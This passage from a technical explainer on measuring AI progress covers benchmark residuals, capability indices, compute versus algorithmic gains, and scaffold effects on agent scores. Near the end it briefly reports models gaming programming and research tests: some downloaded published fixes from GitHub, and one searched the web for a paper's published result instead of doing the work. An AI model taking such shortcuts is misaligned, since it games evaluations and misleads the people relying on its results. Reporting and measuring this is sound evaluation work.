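| Distillation | Retrain with equivalent material from another source in place of the teacher's outputs | The advantage shrinks |
| Wrong compute estimate | Get a better estimate from the chips and training time | The corrected prediction is close to the score |
| Chance | Repeat the test with new random seeds and more questions | The score falls back towards the curve |
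| Selection of a striking case | Calculate the residual of every comparable model | Some models should land this far out anyway |

Leakage and targeted data both raise scores on one kind of test, so unrelated benchmarks cannot distinguish them, but new questions can. Better methods, distillation and an underestimate of compute can all raise a model's residual on every benchmark, so distinguishing them takes records of the training run rather than more benchmarks, and for distillation an ablation as well. No test is specific to better methods, so they are the most plausible explanation only after the others have failed.

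A model that was lucky on one run should score lower on the next. If it instead has a lasting quirk that suits the benchmark, its score should stay high on a repeat, but a writer may still have picked it out of a hundred models because it is striking. If residuals across models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 log-odds, about six or seven models in a hundred would have a residual of 0.606 or more, and the largest would typically be around 1.0. A residual is therefore more informative if the researcher chose the model before seeing its score.

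In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run could explain why Claude Mythos Preview landed above the trend.

### Using a model's other scores as the baseline

A researcher can avoid relying on compute estimates, which may be wrong, by predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. A general improvement in training should produce little gap between the predicted and actual scores, since it would affect all the benchmarks. Any remaining gap mostly reflects factors specific to that benchmark.

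Ho and colleagues found that some developers' models land off the trend on particular benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Targeted training data could explain these results, but so could a scaffold that suits one company's models.

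Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a test for leakage. Their models all came out after MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, but only some came out after the 2025 edition of AIME, on 6 February 2025. Questions from that edition could have leaked only into the later models. They fitted:

log-odds(AIME score) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500 score) + γ × L

L is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for the rest, so leakage should make γ positive. Across 90 models γ was positive, but the p-value was 0.15, so chance alone would produce a shift this large about 15% of the time. This result is too weak to show leakage, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount. Even a clearly positive γ could have had another cause, because developers were also changing how they trained models for mathematics at the time. If the later models had seen more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores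 would be too high, which could hide real leakage.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Following progress over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an old common-sense test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them all on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks, using the method of Ho and colleagues:

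score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

σ is the S-shaped function from before. C_m now stands for the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all these numbers together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models in the original paper. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Neither compute nor release dates go into the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

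The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, GPT-5.4 is estimated at 156.1 (uncertainty range 153 to 164) and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (155 to 166). Because these ranges overlap so much, a gap of this size between two releases means little by itself. The data also lack training compute figures for nearly all the leading closed models of 2026, so we can tell whether such a model is ahead of the trend over time, but not whether it is ahead of a compute curve.

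### Testing for a break in the trend

A new cause of progress might show up as a change in the slope. Epoch AI looked for such a change among the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

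Two lines nearly always fit better than one because they have more freedom to follow the data. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters and are lower for better models. With two lines, AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which is moderate evidence for a break. Refitting on random resamples of the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up, and dates from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

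Ho and colleagues tested how often a search of this kind finds an acceleration that isn't there. They simulated steady progress and counted a false positive whenever the later slope was at least double the earlier one. This happened in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. On the real data, they estimated a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the threshold. Their method is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it cannot establish on its own that progress accelerated.

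### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, are the obvious possible explanation for the break. But OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting breakpoint and just outside the interval. However, 17 points are too few to date a break precisely, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have been improving models before any of them produced long written reasoning.

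Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration without choosing a date for it. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, including a single line, a line with a breakpoint, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It fits each curve to earlier data and scores its predictions of later data, mainly over the following six months, so a curve gets no credit for fitting past noise. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

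The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that allows five submissions and no outside tools. This measure showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Perhaps developers had not trained for such conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect because only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This pattern fits the reasoning explanation, but it also suggests the acceleration may be narrower than the headline figures imply.

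The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not isolate a cause either. Epoch AI points out that longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months. Model type also closely tracks release date, since Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Comparing models that share a base would be more informative. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's dataset lists METR time horizons of 27 minutes for R1 (interval 13 to 51) and 18 minutes for V3 (9 to 34). The difference favours the reasoning explanation, but the intervals overlap too much to settle the question.

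Researchers have since reported another break. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured the speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the index and thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's broader estimate as about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Researchers cannot identify the cause from the slope, so the attribution depends on evidence from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

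### Acceleration depends on the scale

Tests for acceleration assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that nothing guarantees this. The distances between models depend on assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. People also design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so a change in benchmark design could bend the trend even if the models improved steadily. The essay therefore warns that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may come from a shared measurement problem, in which case the two measures do not confirm each other.

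The ECI and time horizons also give very different impressions of the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that a formula fitted to both predicts time horizons fairly well:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

On the original index, the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The formula converts this into a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year. The essay points out that if equal numbers of hours were equal amounts of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. The models rank in the same order on both scales.

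## More computing power or better training methods

A function of compute describes the compute-equivalent gain of a better training method more exactly than the single factor given earlier. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C) FLOP, the new method's gain at that scale is f(C).

The gain is a function of compute because it can differ from one scale to another. Loss usually follows a power law:

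loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute a developer spends, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and α sets how fast the rest falls. If the new method has the constants a′ and α′, setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If α and α′ are equal, the gain does not depend on C, so one number describes it at every scale. If the new method's loss falls faster as compute increases, the gain also increases, so a measured value applies only at the scale where it was measured.

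### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known historical estimate assumes that the gain from better training methods doesn't depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the loss of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Its equation treats each model as if it had more parameters and more training data than it did, by a factor that grows exponentially with publication date. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

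That trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so scale still contributed more. The 2024 paper's Shapley analysis attributes 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to better methods.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure. Their data showed no gain as large as 10,000, and their equation cannot separate better algorithms from better data. The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance target. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months.

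Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the more basic problem that developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes to data some of the gain that came from methods, and it underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when developers with better methods used more data, and at 93% when they used less.

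Some evidence suggests that the bias inflates the estimated rate of progress. Experiments with fixed methods put the exponent for training data at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimate could be about nine times too high. But a rate nine times slower would shrink 22,000 to about 3, less than later experiments found even in tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass, and the 2024 paper attributes the low exponent to the range of model sizes in its data.

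### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher sets both the method and the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000 figure from individual innovations. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. They then swapped one component at a time for an older or alternative version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

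Most innovations brought small gains. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, brought a 1.87-fold gain. A better optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, brought a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions brought a 1.44-fold gain. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

These factors also don't multiply. Reverting four components together removed a 1.33-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts a 3.55-fold gain. Going from a pre-2017 design to the modern Transformer gave a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Removing parts one at a time counts their interactions more than once, as in the earlier example with scale and prompting. An old component may also work worse in a new model than in the one it was designed for, which Gundlach and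 colleagues compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. Published estimates for other innovations bring the total gain to about 76-fold at small scale, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They looked for the missing factor by repeating the comparison at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer can relate all the tokens in its window directly. The Transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. The gain f(C) therefore grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, or about 3.6-fold for every hundredfold increase in C. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one, which takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute according to the fitted curves. The four smaller changes hardly altered the exponent.

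The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. A rule published in 2020 made large models too big for their data, and a 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the gain from the correction. Assuming that developers had followed the old rule, the gain is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³.

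Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, the pieces are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else measured or taken from the literature | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, tokenizers or many small innovations might explain the gap.

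The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Hardly anyone has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. But the same two changes dominate throughout that range, so it is safer to conclude that progress was concentrated in a few innovations than that the total is 3,360.

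The gains from other innovations may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

When a method's advantage grows with compute, scaling up can look like algorithmic progress even if the method hasn't changed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger Transformers until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold over that range of compute, the usual analysis yields an estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, although the algorithm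 stayed the same.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency gains for a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Both rates are correct, but the second is the relevant one for forecasting the next model, since nobody will train an LSTM instead.

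*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how the standard calculation goes wrong. The calculation takes capability to be A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, and finds A by dividing capability by compute. Suppose capability is really min(A, T) × T, and algorithms are good enough that compute is the limit. Capability is then T². If compute grows tenfold and algorithms stay the same, capability grows a hundredfold, and the division wrongly gives a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

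Accounting for scale could greatly change estimates of past efficiency gains. According to Forethought, the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with compute growing as it did, or a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Much of the difference comes from an interaction between scale and methods, so counting it as algorithmic progress, as the time trend does, is a choice about how to divide credit between them.

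### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues, whose decomposition of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 appeared earlier, studied a more recent period and benchmark scores instead of loss. Their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. δ is an effect shared by all models released in the same period, ν is the effect of the developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The estimate for β is 0.789. Each of the three effects converts into a multiple of compute in the same way as a residual:

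M = 10^(effect / β)

For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692 relative to the first, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a typical late-2024 model used to match its performance. The differences between companies are larger, with the most efficient developers getting about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. The differences within companies are also larger, with models at the 90th percentile of efficiency 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

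The top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold, far more than factors of 7.5 or 41, so compute dominates at the frontier even though it explains only 32% of the variation across all the models. Compute's share of the top model's score rose from 77% to 88%. Efficiency matters most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to the drop.

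These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that methods and scale interact, because developers had adopted the Transformer, and the Chinchilla paper had appeared, before the first model in the sample. Mertens and colleagues looked for newer scale-dependent progress by letting β change over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the increase was well within the statistical error. The 88% attributed to compute therefore applies to developers already using the Transformer. The same compute spent on LSTMs would probably have achieved much less.

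### How well the conclusion holds up

The weakest input is the training compute of closed models. The analysis assumes that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all the final training runs in its 2024 budget, including GPT-4.5's. At the lowest prices and highest chip efficiencies they use for other companies, that sum buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of scale falls from 2.9 log-odds to 2.1, out of a total gain of 2.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but its contribution would no longer exceed the total gain.

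Dropping the models with outside estimates gives a similar answer. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8 log-odds. (The other entries that Mertens and colleagues give for this comparison don't add up to their printed total, so they deserve little weight.)

β depends on which models are included in the fit. For the larger half of the major developers' models, it is only 0.467. With that slope, the increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 accounts for 1.7 log-odds, or about 70% of the gain. The estimate of shared progress is even less reliable. The published coefficients imply a factor of 7.5 for all models, 2.2 for all major developers' models and 51 for the larger half of those. The 2.2 is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

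The company and period effects also include more than training algorithms. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a company's advantage. Microsoft, one of the two most efficient developers in their data, built its Phi models largely on synthetic text. The period effect includes anything that spread through the industry. If most developers began to include more exam-style questions in their training data, the effect would appear as shared technical progress. The results for MATH Level 5 are consistent with this. Shared progress there was 11-fold and the spread between models 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Compute remained the main factor at the frontier, at 73–75%.

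The data also end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because their inference compute was unknown. Including them makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although scale remains the largest factor. The 80–90% figure therefore describes a period when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, and it would be a mistake to apply it to 2026 models.

### Better algorithms or better data

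"Better methods" in these studies includes better data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the progress came from better data, and Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports this at small scale. It trained models on combinations of seven published training recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest dataset gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

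Changing the recipe and the dataset together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so these gains overlap as well. Patel and Han call the two mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute, so both findings can be true.

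The advantage of better data may not carry over to large models. Careful selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can make use of mediocre text, and may run short of data if developers filter too much. The advantage also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a dataset with a lot of scientific papers, legal opinions and code, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from data that suits the benchmarks.

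A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, for about $73 of computing instead of $43,000. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Nobody has measured this split, but it shows how several modest improvements can multiply into a large one.

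### Reinforcement learning and the compute outside the final run

Newer estimates try to include post-training and are higher. The capability-index paper by Ho and colleagues covers some post-training, but it included too few models to test whether the gains depend on scale. Epoch AI's review gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
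|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, across published models | about 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss relative to an LSTM, with growing compute | about 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, some post-training | 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |

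Averaging these numbers would be wrong because they measure different things. The lowest comes from a controlled experiment at a fixed small scale. In the higher ones, compute, data and post-training change along with the algorithms. Epoch AI points out that a 10-fold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the differences between their designs. It suggests two explanations, better data and a few innovations that help more at larger scales, but doubts that either is enough alone.

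No one has published a clean function from compute to capability gain for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about 10 times more training compute. However, these models also write much longer answers, and the estimate doesn't count the extra compute this takes when they are used. The gain probably depends on scale too, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right, and a weak model earns few rewards. Millidge similarly argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn rewards. Crediting such a gain to the new method alone would leave out the scale that helped make it possible.

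A gain that appears to come from a better method can also depend on compute used outside the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. In a regression on the final run's compute, a training recipe found through thousands of experiments, or a dataset written by a larger model, counts as efficiency, even though the developer used compute to produce it.

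## Prompts, tools and sampling with the model held fixed

Elicitation is easier to isolate than better training methods, because an evaluator can test the same weights with the old and the new prompt or scaffold. Chance can still produce a difference, so the evaluator should also rerun the old setup unchanged.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source programming scaffold (often called a harness). Each release ran the same model on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The share of problems solved did not rise significantly, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Fifty problems are too few to detect a gain of a few points, but a large gain would probably have shown. Users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update that changed only the scaffold.

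### Step-by-step prompting and its value in training compute

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems if the prompt contained a few examples of worked reasoning, which led the models to write out their own intermediate steps before answering. On two sets of mathematical word problems, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM with this kind of prompt scored higher than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with an ordinary prompt.

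Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used such pairs to express improvements as compute-equivalent gains. They looked for a smaller model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's as a lower bound on the gain. Both PaLM models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio is the ratio of their parameter counts in billions, 540/62, or about 9.

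Where no such pair existed, they sometimes drew a straight line through scores and the logarithm of compute. One case was LATS, a scaffold that explores many possible actions as a branching tree and reflects on failures. On a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, with roughly ten times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold:

10^(39/15) ≈ 400

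The line rests on two points, so they consider this figure very uncertain.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates that most of the improvements it surveyed helped more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Many of these improvements involved fine-tuning, so these figures don't measure the effect of elicitation alone. The table shows estimates for changes that leave the weights unchanged.

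| Change | Comparison | Equivalent rise in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters beats 175 billion on one language benchmark | More than 26 (about 2 on two others) |
| Step-by-step prompting | PaLM 62B beats 540B on word problems | About 9 |
| LATS scaffold | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on short programming problems | More than 10 |
| 1,000 times as many attempts | AlphaCode with 300 million parameters beats 9 billion on programming contests | More than 100 |

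The conversion to equivalent training compute is rough for several reasons. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark, and researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their method does well. If extra training compute hardly helps on a benchmark, even a small improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One of Davidson and colleagues' straight-line fits, for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, gave a factor of 1.2 million. Some scaffolds also let a model act in ways that no bare model can, so no amount of training compute is equivalent.

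PaLM 540B had also trained on too little data for its size, which made scaling look less effective than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with another family of models, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless. The new benchmarks were mostly less mathematical, which explains part of the fall from 9. A single factor for step-by-step prompting therefore means little unless the models and task are specified.

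These methods also use more compute when the model runs. Step-by-step prompting used up to 10 times as much per answer and LATS about 80 times as much, so part of what looks like a gain without extra compute is a shift of compute from training to use.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new scaffolds

Most new AI systems combine a new model with a new scaffold. To separate the two, an evaluator can run each model under each scaffold:

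| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | The old system's score | What the old weights can do with the new aids |
| New model | What the new weights can do without the new aids | The new system's score |

Comparing the two cells in a row gives the scaffold's effect on one model, and comparing the two cells in a column gives the effect of changing the model under one scaffold. If the scaffold helps one model more than the other, model and scaffold interact, as scale and prompting did in the earlier example.

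Published scores often cover only three of the four combinations of old and new model with old and new tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of problems with a scaffold called SWE-agent and 49.0% with SWE-agent plus extra tools. Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2% with the extra tools. If the tools are changed first, they add 15.4 points and the new model adds 24.2. But if Opus 4 would score 70% without the extra tools, changing the model first would add 36.4 points, and the tools would then add only 3.2. Anthropic also released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, so the 15.4-point gain may partly come from new weights.

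With more models and scaffolds, the same logic becomes an equation. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores into parts that we can write as:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α is the model's average advantage over μ, and β is the scaffold's. γ is the interaction, meaning how much better or worse this model does in this scaffold than α and β predict. ε is the variation between repeated runs.

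Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 points across the scaffolds, the Goose scaffold averaged 62.5 across the models, and the overall average was 65.0. Without an interaction, Qwen in Goose should score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, so the interaction γ is about −24. They ran each combination only once, so γ can't be separated from the noise ε, but run-to-run variation over 274 tasks is very unlikely to reach 24 points. For the other nine models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5 to 9.5 points apart.

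### What must be equal

The inference budget, the amount of computation a system may use while it works, is probably the most common confounder. A new scaffold can raise the score just by letting the model generate more text. In an early experiment, METR (2024) built a scaffold that generated eight possible actions at every step and used a separately trained model to choose one. To control for budget, METR allowed every agent up to 500,000 tokens per task and checked that scores had levelled off before that limit.

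Applying the same limits to two setups can still favour one of them. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a model that scored 66.6 when it wrote a missing piece of code directly, but 39.6 as an agent limited to ten steps, because it had to find the relevant files first. With 75 steps, the agent scored 63.5. A test at a single step limit would have measured the limit as much as the scaffold, so it is better to report scores at several limits.

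The number of attempts and the rule for choosing an answer must be the same across the results being compared. Counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts is right measures something different from scoring a single submitted answer. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if some method, such as a majority vote or a program that runs tests, can pick out the right answer. If a newly trained model chooses the answer, the system includes new weights, and the experiment no longer isolates elicitation.

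Limits on time and answer length can matter just as much. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, trailed two others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The model's responses sometimes reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not ask it to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected problems from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This suggests that the limit was part of the cause, though chance could also explain the increase (p = 0.076).

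A model with internet access can pass a programming test by finding the published fix instead of writing its own. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because engineers usually improve a scaffold while watching one model use it. METR acknowledged in 2024 that it had developed its methods mainly on GPT-4 and transferred them to GPT-3.5, so it may have overestimated the gap between the two. Connecting a scaffold to a benchmark also takes work, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

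### What recent experiments found

Liu and Han's own experiment is unusually informative because it repeats unchanged runs. They tested seven models in three scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of problems. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On 445 easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 1.2.

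They also compared old and new scaffolds directly. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard problems in a current release of Claude Code, and using a release from a year earlier changed the result by at most one problem. The comparison could have missed a small gain, since a test with 45 problems would reveal a 13-point difference only about half the time. METR (2026) got a similar result on its time-horizon tasks. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than the same model in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code hardly changed its result.

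Other experiments found much larger effects. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, used 39 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper's code and data. Their scores show how much the apparent gain from a new model can depend on the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.7% | 92.3% | 2.6 |
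| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0 |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 17.9 |

The OpenCode row is a poor comparison because Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering and Opus 4.6 did not. Neither model reasoned before answering in CORE-Agent, so the last row is a better comparison. Each task counts for 2.6 points, so the gain in Claude Code is a single task.

The same study found an even larger scaffold effect with GPT-5.4, which scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning setting. One task shows how a model and a scaffold can interact. Under CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 repaired them and solved the task, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted the wrong number. GPT-5.4 solved the same task in Codex.

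*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general research tasks, with hypotheses published in advance. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points if runs stopped by a software fault are excluded, or 14 if they count as failures. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap.

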